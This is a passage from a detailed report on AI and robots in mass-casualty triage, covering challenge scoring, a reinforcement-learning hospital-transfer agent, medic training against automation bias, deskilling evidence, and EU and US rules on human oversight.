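The joint part used a weighted average of five measures. The results in this example are invented, and each measure is assumed to run from 0 to 100, as the gate scores do.

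| Measure | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treated before they died | 20% | 70 | 14 |
| Speed and accuracy of the machines in locating casualties | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| Speed and accuracy of the machines' initial triage | 25% | 60 | 15 |
| Accuracy of evacuation priorities after assessment and treatment | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |
| Correct choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% | 40 | 6 |
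| Total | 100% | | 62.5 |

If the medics had treated every severely injured casualty in time, the first result would have risen from 70 to 100 and the total from 62.5 to 68.5.

A team earned a further 15 points if its machines operated autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. This bonus is worth as much as raising the share of severely injured casualties treated by 75 percentage points. If two teams had identical results on the other four measures, a team that treated a quarter of these casualties and earned the bonus would tie with one that treated all of them but missed it.

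Rewarding autonomy makes sense if each robot operator could otherwise be helping casualties. But an all-or-nothing bonus can distort decisions near the threshold. An operator who sees a robot searching the wrong building may hesitate to take over if doing so would drop the team to 59%, just below the threshold. Deducting points for each minute of human control would remove the threshold, though operators would still have some reason to hesitate.

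The 40% supervision that Fabbretti reports is exactly the maximum allowed for the bonus. RoboScout may have planned its runs to meet that threshold, or the figure may come from the rule rather than a measurement. Either way, it is weak evidence of how much supervision the robots would need elsewhere.

### What the score leaves out

Half of the weighted score depends on how well the machines locate and triage casualties. Most of the rest depends on the final outcome, which may not show how medics and machines reached it. None of the five measures counts how often a medic followed wrong advice.

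Suppose two teams each set evacuation priorities for 50 casualties. The first team's machine gets 40 right, and the medics correct six of the ten errors but change one right answer to a wrong one, leaving 45 right. The second team's machine gets 45 right and that team's medics accept every answer, so both teams score 90%.

If thick smoke reduced both machines to 30 right answers and the first team's medics behaved as before, they would correct 12 of the 20 errors, change about one right answer to a wrong one, and end with 41. The second team would end with 30. The original scores did not show that the second team depended entirely on its machine.

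DARPA could reveal the difference by planting a few wrong reports in the joint runs and giving credit to teams whose medics caught them.

The score also doesn't measure workload separately. A medic who treats enough casualties in a short exercise may be close to exhaustion, and the same pace could lead to mistakes in an incident that lasts all night. The score doesn't subtract what the same medics could have achieved without robots either, so two teams could both treat 70% of the severely injured in time even if the robots sped up one team's medics and slowed down the other's.

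### Dividing the work

Medics and robots gain little from doing the same job side by side. Josh Gaus, an engineer on RoboScout, says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots will miss things that weren't in their training data, while people are good at recognising unusual cases. He would use drones to get an overview of the scene and send robots into areas that are dangerous for people.

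RoboScout trained its injury models on more than 4,000 colour images and about 1,000 thermal and three-dimensional ones, according to Fabbretti. Even a much larger set would not include every combination of wound, clothing and posture. The program might miss an injury in a man sitting upright in a car with his coat closed, while a medic might notice that he is holding his side and answering slowly.

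In the University of Maryland's *Robots to the Rescue*, Paley describes the broader goal of reproducing a medic's assessment when the scene is too dangerous or there are too few medics to look at everyone in the first ten minutes. The two aims are compatible if robots assess the casualties medics can't yet reach, and medics then replace those assessments with their own.

The map has to show who has done what, or two medics may run to the same red icon while nobody goes to the next one. A medic could claim a casualty with one tap, and the software could cancel the claim if she did not arrive. The map should also keep the provisional mark on any casualty assessed only by a robot.

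### Sending patients to hospital in the Toronto simulation

After triage, someone has to decide which hospital each patient goes to. Liu, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Optimize Patient Transfer and Resource Utilization During Mass-Casualty Incidents*, tested an AI agent on this task with six trauma surgeons and 24 medical trainees. Each participant commanded a simulated incident in the Toronto area. A screen showed the patients' injuries, travel times, and each hospital's resources, such as operating rooms, ventilators and blood.

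Participants handled an incident with 20 patients and then one with 60. They did each twice, once alone and once with the option of asking the agent for suggestions, which they could accept or decline. Whether they worked alone or with the agent first varied between participants, so that practice would not favour either arrangement.

| | 20 patients, alone | 20 patients, with AI | 60 patients, alone | 60 patients, with AI |
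|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the last decision | 53 min | 39 min | 133 min | 73 min |
| Patients who died | 1.17% | 0.17% | 6.43% | 2.87% |
| Needed resources available at the chosen hospital | 90.2% | 98.1% | 81.3% | 93.0% |

In the smaller incident, the death rates amount to seven deaths across all 30 runs without AI and one death with it. In the larger incident, average deaths per run fell from 3.9 to 1.7 with AI. Participants' workload ratings also roughly halved, from 63.7 to 31.4 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

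The AI's advice removed the difference between surgeons and trainees. In the larger incident, surgeons working alone lost 4.5% of patients and trainees lost 6.9%. With the advice, surgeons lost 3.0% and trainees 2.9%. This is promising for a service with no trauma surgeon available to direct transfers. But both groups may have mostly accepted the agent's suggestions, which would have given the surgeons' experience little chance to affect the result.

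Liu and colleagues report that the agent did even better when it assigned patients by itself. This is consistent with the general finding that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, but the human had little opportunity to help in the simulation.

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points and gradually favours the actions that earn more. It practised on 10,000 simulated incidents. For a critical patient who goes to a level 1 hospital, the best equipped kind, the points are:

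Points = 300 × (share of needed resources available) + 300 × (1 − time to arrival / time the patient can survive untreated)

The second 300 falls to 150 at a level 2 hospital and to 0 at level 3. Suppose a woman can survive for 60 minutes without treatment. A level 1 hospital with everything she needs is 30 minutes away, and a level 2 hospital with half of it is 15 minutes away:

Level 1: 300 × 1 + 300 × 0.5 = 450

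Level 2: 300 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.75 = 262.5

The agent has reason to choose the longer journey, which is sensible if the numbers are right. In the simulation, the agent receives each patient's severity and needs as facts, but at a real scene a medic or robot may have got them wrong. The study also judged the participants on survival and matching resources, the same measures the agent was trained to improve.

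The scoring also reflects a moral decision. If a patient dies after the agent has chosen a hospital, it loses 300 points for a level 1 hospital but only 100 for a level 3. The agent therefore scores better by sending a patient who is likely to die to a smaller hospital, which keeps a place at the trauma centre for someone who might live. This is close to putting the patient in the expectant category, but it results from penalties the designers set rather than a decision by anyone at the scene.

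The results are a reason to let such an agent propose every transfer, and perhaps make routine ones itself. The disaster specialists surveyed by Franc and colleagues also favoured using AI for this kind of logistical work. The case for removing the commander altogether is weaker. With advice, an average of 1.7 patients still died in each large incident, so a perfect agent working alone could have saved at most 1.7 more per incident on average. One unreported road closure could cause as many deaths if the agent kept sending ambulances towards it.

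A better test of the commander's value would give participants information that the agent lacked. A hospital might call to say that its generator had failed, or a driver might report a flooded underpass. Researchers could then compare the harm participants prevented by using this information with the harm they caused by rejecting good suggestions. If participants used the information well and otherwise left the agent alone, a service could reasonably keep commanders on the loop without asking them to approve every transfer.

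### Hands, ears and attention

The Toronto participants worked at a computer and had no casualties to treat. A medic at the scene can't read a phone and watch someone's breathing at the same time. If a report arrives while she is tightening a tourniquet, she either stops to read it or leaves it unread.

One solution is for a team member to watch the map and tell the others where to go. But that person then examines nobody. In a team of four, the other three must work at least a third faster than before to make up for it:

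Required speed-up = n / (n − 1) = 4 / 3 ≈ 1.33

If one member of a team of ten coordinates full-time, the other nine need to work only about 11% faster to make up for it. Large teams can therefore justify a coordinator more easily than small ones, and a pair of medics could hardly justify one. This calculation assumes that everyone works at the same rate and that only speed matters. A coordinator might be worth more if she got the team to a few bleeding casualties in time.

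Voice messages leave the medic's eyes free, but a disaster scene may be full of engines, alarms and people shouting. A robot's voice could drown out a casualty's quiet answer, and a medic might not know which of several robots had called her. Noise can also distort the robot's assessment. If a robot asks a man whether he can hear it and records no reply, he may be unconscious, or he may not have heard the question over a generator. The robot should report the noise level along with the lack of a reply, so that the medic knows to check.

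Thick or bloody gloves make small buttons hard to press, and taking them off takes time and exposes the medic to blood. Large buttons and voice commands would help, though noise interferes with voice commands. In darkness, a bright screen makes it harder to see into the shadows afterwards and can reveal a soldier's position. Developers would miss these problems if they tested their app only in a lit room with clean hands.

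### Lost links and old reports

Robots are most useful in cellars and collapsed buildings, where radio signals are often weakest. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security took first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a robot dog and mobile ad hoc networks, in which radios relay one another's messages without fixed towers. One reason for the work was unreliable radio coverage deep inside buildings, according to a programme manager quoted in Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026).

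A robot that loses its communication link in a cellar must either keep searching or go back to report. If it finds a woman bleeding heavily in the first room and then searches five more, the medics may learn about her several minutes late. It should go back at once to report a casualty like her, but it could finish searching before reporting a man with a sprained ankle. A second robot at the cellar door could relay messages, but that would leave one fewer robot to search.

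When the medics' map shows nobody in a cellar, they need to know whether a robot has searched it and found nobody or has not reported yet. Shading the areas a robot has searched, and showing the time of its last contact, would prevent medics from mistaking missing data for an all-clear. If the whole link fails, they have to go back to manual procedures.

Reports also age while medics work through the list. Suppose a robot assesses a casualty two minutes after the search begins, and that casualty is tenth on the list of a medic who enters at five minutes. If she spends 100 seconds on each person, she reaches the casualty at 20 minutes, when the report is 18 minutes old.

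The faster casualties get worse, the sooner a robot's assessment goes out of date. Suppose each casualty has a 2% chance per minute of changing category, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of no change after t minutes is then 0.98^t, which is 94% after 3 minutes and 70% after 18. If the robot's original assessment had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that it was right and still applies after 18 minutes is about 56%. In reality, the rate varies by injury, and someone with a deep wound will change faster than someone with a broken finger. Even so, giving robots a head start helps the medic most with the first few casualties, and a robot's second visit is most valuable to the people at the end of the medic's list.

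An app could show each report's age beside the icon and fade the icon's colour as time passed. The colour would have to fade faster for some injuries than for others. Otherwise a medic might ignore a reliable report on a stable patient and trust a five-minute-old report on someone who is bleeding.

### Putting the information in the medic's view

Augmented reality overlays digital information on what a person sees, for example through a headset. A medic could keep both her hands free while she looks at a casualty and sees his priority and the time of his last assessment displayed beside him. This would avoid some of the problems with phones, but a badly placed label could cover a wound or distract her from a change in his breathing.

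In *Human Factors Design and Evaluation of Augmented Reality*, Nelson (2024) worked with emergency responders to develop augmented reality tools, including a prompt for initial sorting, an aid for assessing patients and a virtual triage tag. Nelson tested the tag first in a laboratory without a disaster scenario, then with virtual patients and finally with actors. Testing in stages lets designers fix an unreadable tag before they organise a realistic exercise. The later stages matter because responders have to move around a real body, talk to the patient and use their hands.

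Speed and accuracy have to be judged together. If a headset added 10 seconds to each assessment and raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, assessing 54 casualties would take nine more minutes of responder time, or a little over two minutes each for a team of four, and about five more people would get the right category. The extra time is worthwhile if those five are bleeding patients who would otherwise have waited, but not if they are lightly injured people whom medics would have ranked slightly too high.

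A virtual tag is also visible only to people with the equipment. A police officer carrying a stretcher would see no tag on the patient, and another medic's headset would not show it if the radio link had failed. Until everyone at the scene can see the same information, the casualty still needs a physical tag, and somebody has to update both tags.

Nelson also examined whether racial bias affects how responders triage virtual patients and actors, since such bias is known to worsen care for patients of colour in emergency rooms. A display that prompts the medic to check the same signs in every patient might leave less room for bias, but one that shows her a biased program's priority before she has looked at the patient could make her own judgement worse. Testers therefore need to include patients and responders from different groups, measure the average error and compare errors between those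 groups.

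## Training responders to work with triage machines

A medic who joins a team with triage robots already knows how to sort casualties. She also has to learn where the robots make mistakes and how to check their advice in a few seconds, override it, work without it, and hand over a casualty whom a robot has assessed. She can practise each skill separately before using them all in a full exercise.

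| Skill | Drill | Best support for the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Say where the machine fails | Look at ten scenes, predict which readings will be wrong or missing, then compare with the robot's report | One experiment outside medicine, with mixed results |
| Check advice quickly | Name the injury that would make the machine's category wrong and look for it within 20 seconds | Opinion |
| Override it | Receive wrong categories without warning and replace them | Laboratory experiments with students |
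| Carry on without it | Lose the link partway through an exercise and finish on paper | Before-and-after studies of ordinary triage training |
| Hand over a casualty | Tell the next crew what the robot measured, when, and what nobody has checked | Opinion |

A quick check is useful only if it could prove the machine wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden faults. They often missed the faults but felt highly confident, because they ran general checks that produced no evidence of the fault or misread the evidence they found. A medic makes a similar mistake if she only asks a man tagged "minimal" how he feels, when the robot's most likely error is to miss blood under his coat. Before each check, the instructor should ask her what she would expect to find if the machine were wrong.

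At handover, the responder should describe the casualty in her own words instead of reading out the screen. She might say, "A robot saw him twelve minutes ago and found no bleeding. I've checked his airway, but nobody has looked under his coat." AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, describes a "generation effect", in which people remember information better if they produced it themselves. This is a general point about memory, so the benefit for handovers is a guess.

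### Warning people about failures and letting them see one

Telling people that a machine can fail has much less effect than letting them experience a failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a Berlin experiment in which 24 engineering students worked with an automated aid that raised alarms for faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and diagnosed them. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults that occurred during training.

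In the test that followed, when the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training, but at a disaster someone could die because of that first miss.

When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had found the opposite pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they watched the system no more closely while the aid reported nothing. A medic who has practised with robots that assign wrong categories may therefore still trust a map that wrongly shows a room as empty, so she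 needs to practise with both kinds of failure.

Practice with wrong diagnoses makes people less likely to follow them later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), randomly assigned 88 students to different sequences of failures. Of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure, nine (20.4%) followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start. But the two failures were at most about two hours apart, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last until the next disaster.

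Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information that contradicted it, and four of those five seem not to have taken it in. An instructor who records only whether a medic looked under the coat would miss this problem. The medic should say what she found before she accepts the machine's category.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This conclusion fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18% of the students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the next one.

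### Trials with doctors and medical students

Doctors who have studied AI can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

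Doctors given correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average scores understate the harm from faulty advice because the faulty set included correct advice for three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

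The trial cannot show whether the AI training worked, because every doctor had taken the course. Testing the training would require four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each given either correct or faulty advice. If the course worked, faulty advice would lower the trained doctors' scores less than the untrained doctors' scores.

Students also find it hard to tell when AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They had noticed its influence but apparently could not tell whether it had helped. Instructors therefore have to show trainees,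 case by case, which changes were improvements.

Teaching people about one system's weak spots has had mixed results. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), people and an AI were each about 79% accurate on an image task, but people working with the AI scored only 77.2%. Those who first learned where the AI tended to fail did 5.4% better than those who did not. On multiple-choice questions, where the AI was far more accurate than the people, similar training made no difference. Such training may help most with findings that medics and robots judge about equally well.

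### An exercise with 40 casualties

A service could combine all five skills in one exercise with 40 simulated casualties and eight machine mistakes. No trial has tested this design.

Medics would work in pairs, as they did in the exercises in *Primary mass casualty incident triage* (Dittmar, Wolf and colleagues, 2018). One examines the casualties while the other records the results, and they swap roles halfway through. The original exercises used dummies with cards that described the injuries and vital signs. In this exercise, the card for a hidden wound should be under the dummy's coat, so that the medic finds it only if she looks there. Pairs in the original exercises took about 35 seconds per dummy, so 40 dummies would take about 24 minutes.

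| Mistakes | What the screen shows | What the medic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A bleeding casualty as delayed or minimal | Find the wound and raise the priority |
| 2 | An old report on a casualty who has since got worse | Notice the report's age and reassess |
| 2 | A lightly injured casualty as immediate | Lower the priority |
| 1 | A room with a casualty in it as searched and empty | Look inside |

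The medics should know that the machine can be wrong, but not how often or where. They see its category first, as they would in the field, so the scores are simpler than A and B. One score is the share of the machine's 32 right answers that they accept, and the other is the share of its 8 wrong answers that they reject and correct. The four medics in this table are invented.

| Medic | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused | Correct in total | d′ |
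|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 32 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| Ignores the machine | 24 of 32 | 6 of 8 | 30 of 40 | 1.3 |
| Checks selectively | 30 of 32 | 6 of 8 | 36 of 40 | 2.2 |
| Suspects everything | 18 of 32 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 40 | 1.3 |

The last column shows how well she tells wrong advice from right. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend this measure for testing people who check automated work:

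d′ = z(share of wrong advice refused) − z(share of right advice refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 6.25% becomes −1.53. The suspicious medic refuses more wrong advice than anyone else because she refuses more advice of every kind, right or wrong. She is no better at recognising wrong advice than the medic who ignores the machine. A service that scored only refusals of wrong advice would still rank her first.

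Eight machine mistakes in an exercise are too few to grade one person. A medic who refuses wrong advice 75% of the time would catch all eight in about one exercise in ten, and four or fewer in about one in nine. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 wrong and 100 right cases leave a standard error of about 0.25 in d′. With the selective medic's results, the standard error would be about 0.6. She would need 13 exercises to see 100 wrong cases. The scores are still useful for feedback on the day, and a service can pool them across its staff to judge whether the training works.

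Instructors should also count the most dangerous errors separately. Dittmar and colleagues call it critical under-triage when a medic puts a casualty who needs immediate treatment in any lower category. A pair that gets 36 of 40 answers right has done well overall, but less well if two of the four errors left bleeding casualties until last.

The pair then repeats the exercise with 40 new casualties, but the link fails after the tenth, so they finish on paper. Instructors measure accuracy and time for the other 30, check whether anyone is missing from the list, and compare the paper and electronic records when the link returns. If a pair scores 90% with the machine and 75% without it, the machine is probably helping, and the medics may need more practice without it. Half the pairs should do the second run first, so that practice does not distort the comparison.

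### How often the machine should be wrong in training

In this exercise, the machine is wrong 20% of the time. If the real machine were wrong 2% of the time, medics training at that rate would have to sort 400 casualties, on average, to see eight mistakes. That would give them little practice at catching errors, but training at a much higher rate may teach them to distrust a good machine.

Some evidence supports the fear of lasting distrust. In Reichenbach and colleagues' Berlin experiment, trust fell sharply after a single wrong diagnosis. It recovered slowly as correct diagnoses followed, but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, also found studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after errors even though the AI was performing as expected. But lower trust did little damage in the Berlin experiment. Students who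 had seen an early failure checked 97.4% of the relevant information, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Extra checks would take more time for a medic who has to walk to each casualty than for someone clicking on a screen.

Airports face a similar problem because real bombs in luggage are extremely rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the usual solution, which is to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners see more threats and find out whether they caught them.

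Experiments suggest that this helps people find rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. It made little difference whether the added displays came in one block or were scattered through the task.

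In later work, students searched for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Practice with hidden bleeding may therefore do little to help a medic notice an out-of-date report. The researchers also concluded that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. If the same is true in triage, planted mistakes work because they lead medics to expect more mistakes than the machine makes.

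A reasonable compromise is a short session with frequent mistakes, followed by a longer one at roughly the machine's real error rate. Instructors should tell medics beforehand that the first session exaggerates the rate, and what the real rate is. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports that malfunctions in an automated car temporarily lowered people's trust, and that clear information beforehand could prevent the drop. The two-session plan is opinion, since nobody in these studies was sorting casualties. A service should also expect medics to catch a smaller share of mistakes in the field than in the first session, because people miss a larger share of mistakes when they are rare.

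### Losing the ability to work without the machine

Doctors who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. The main evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study compared 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study compared two three-month periods, so differences in the patients or the season could also have contributed to the fall.

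A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth 5 millimetres or larger in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had significantly gained or lost skill.

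The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Among experienced doctors, the Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so there is little evidence about the inexperienced group. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI entirely for that phase, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it while their clinics were using it routinely. A medic whose link fails during an incident is in a situation closer to that of the Polish doctors.

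Neither result applies easily to disaster triage. These doctors had hundreds of chances to practise, and AI may have changed how they used those chances. Most responders hardly ever sort a large number of casualties, so they have little practice to lose by using a machine. Emergency nurses and dispatchers are more comparable to these doctors because they sort patients every day.

Responders lose triage skill over time. Dittmar and colleagues tested professional German paramedics after a four-hour course and again about 15 months later, and the share of casualties they triaged correctly fell from 84% to 71%. The paramedics could consult the written procedure during both tests. After a 45-minute refresher lecture, accuracy rose to 88%. The study had no comparison group, and the people tested changed between sessions, with only nine paramedics taking part in both of the first two. Still, the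 drop is large, and if it was steady, accuracy fell below 80% in less than five months.

*Improved and sustained triage skills in firemen after a short training intervention* is more encouraging. Firefighters' triage skills showed no significant decline six months after one hour of SALT training. However, 41% of them did not take the last test, and they may have been the ones who had forgotten the most. Dittmar and colleagues cite another study in which SALT skills had already declined after three months. They recommend yearly refreshers, which seems like the minimum a service should provide.

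Triage machines could make the problem worse by giving services a reason to stop practising without them. Gan and Gan model an organisation that chooses how much practice to pay for. In their example, a better automated checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker is working. But the organisation then stops routine practice, and its staff detect only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with the weaker checker. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from observing real staff.

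A promise to retrain responders after a failure is little use, because a disaster is over long before retraining could help. Responders must already be skilled enough when it happens. If skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to have an effect, staff need to start 37% above the minimum, because 1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37.

Other industries set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan cite US rules under which an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. A reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. A triage equivalent might be 40 simulated casualties every quarter without the machine, which would take about 24 minutes. That figure is a suggestion, and a service should adjust it if test scores fall. The service should also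 record the practice. In 2016, US auditors found that the aviation regulator could not tell how often pilots flew manually, even though it had encouraged manual flying three years earlier.

### What existing courses teach

Hospitals have the most detailed training. In the Istanbul study, Boğa divided the nurses' three days of training among the AI-supported system and the two conventional ones. The training included 30 written scenarios, 15 realistic simulations and supervised work with real patients. To qualify on each system, nurses had to score 80% on theory and 90% in practical tests. Those marks are demanding, but the assessment would be more informative if it separately tested whether nurses refuse wrong advice.

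Hospital specialties have begun to write curricula as well. Pedersen and colleagues mention one from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy on using AI safely and effectively. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainee emergency doctors may treat language models as "answer engines" and practise their own reasoning less. The warning is based partly on surveys and opinion papers.

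Elliott and Edwards (2026), in *Human, hybrid and automated education in paramedic practice*, discuss which parts of paramedic education AI could take over. They would keep people in charge of teaching paramedics to deliver bad news, explain an uncertain prognosis and show empathy, and they see promise in combining people and AI for simulation. These proposals are about using AI to teach paramedics rather than teaching paramedics to question AI.

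There is even less military material on this training. Team Chiron's slides, *Human-Machine Teaming for Stand-off Triage*, list simulated AI-assisted triage as training "to build trust and familiarity". Trust alone would not help medics tell right advice from wrong. Umlauf and colleagues call for urgent research on decision support for medics but do not set out a training course.

| Trainees | Content | Evidence |
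|---|---|---|
| Triage nurses (Boğa) | Theory, scenarios, simulations and real patients | Used in one hospital study that did not compare training methods |
| Medical students (Hayden and colleagues) | Lecture and one case with a chatbot | Pilot without an untrained group |
| Paramedics (Elliott and Edwards) | Division of teaching between people and AI | Expert opinion |
| Military medics (Team Chiron) | Simulated triage with AI | Expert opinion |

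If a service can change only one thing, it should add wrong machine advice and casualties the machine has missed to the exercises it already runs. Controlled experiments support this, although the participants were students at a desk. The second priority is a yearly refresher without the machine, which is supported by before-and-after results from real paramedics. The quarterly minimum, the spoken checks and the handover drill are supported only by opinion, but they are easy enough to try while measuring whether they work.

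## What the law requires of human oversight, and who answers for errors

The European Union will soon legally require training for people who oversee triage machines. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI that classifies emergency calls and AI that decides where to send ambulances, firefighters or police first. They also include, in the Act's awkward wording, the dispatching "of emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

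In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that last phrase covers software that ranks patients in an emergency department. Read literally, it would refer to dispatching a triage system, which makes little sense. The draft also classifies as high-risk a program that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening condition, much like the one in Copenhagen. Programs that only transcribe calls and simulators for training responders are not high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so these examples could change.

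In an example that closely resembles the disaster robots, a commander's display combines data from responders, robots and drones to show where casualties are and, for instance, their body temperature. The Commission would exempt this display because it arranges facts without evaluating them for triage. The Penn team's map would probably not be exempt, because its icons are coloured by urgency. Selling the map and the ranking program separately would not help, because the Commission treats components that work together as one system. A maker also cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring a medic to approve every tag.

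### When the duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device. Triage software that diagnoses injuries may well be a medical device, in which case its maker would probably have until August 2028.

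A private ambulance company could keep using a program it installed before the start date without meeting the new duties, as long as nobody significantly changes the design. Systems already in use by then that are intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An army's battlefield triage system is therefore exempt. The exemption does not cover a city ambulance service's use of the same system.

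### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares them with the situation of one medic who has 54 casualties.

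| What the overseer must be able to do | What the medic can do at the scene |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Learn the limits beforehand, but not watch the system while treating someone |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember the warning, which may not change what she does |
| Interpret the output correctly | Do so if the message tells her what the robot could not see |
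| Disregard or override the output | Change a tag with one tap, if she has a reason to doubt it |
| Stop the system safely | Press the button, but perhaps lose the casualty map |

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these protections. A maker might satisfy the wording of Article 14 by putting a warning on the screen, but the Berlin experiment with engineering students suggests that giving responders practice with a failing machine would protect casualties better than a warning would.

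Article 14 requires the stop button to halt the system "in a safe state", which for triage should mean that the list of casualties stays visible and existing tags stop changing. The commander is better placed than a medic who is treating someone to decide whether to stop the system for everyone.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each triage tag. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data. A service could therefore keep the medic on the loop, provided she could still oversee the system effectively.

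Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An ambulance service must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Digital Omnibus kept the requirement for trained overseers but weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to support the development of that understanding.

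Article 26 does not mention time. "Support" could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the reviews, but the Act sets no minimum. A service could train one medic well, give her full authority and still give her only five minutes for 18 minutes of reviews.

The service must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The legal paragraph that sets this duty has no exception for emergencies, although an unconscious casualty can't take in the information. The service could inform conscious casualties by loudspeaker and tell the others, or their families, later.

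Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the maker's duties as well as its own if it gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, an ambulance service that set up a general chatbot to rank emergency calls would have to document, test and certify the resulting system.

### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

US law has no equivalent of Article 26 for triage software. The main question is whether the software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. The table applies these criteria to a robot at a disaster and to an emergency department tool that uses vital signs from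 the patient's record.

| Criterion | Triage robot | Emergency department tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Fails, because it analyses camera and radar data | Probably passes if it uses single readings |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Probably fails, because its inputs are raw signals | Passes |
| Supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Probably fails if it assigns a category | Unclear |
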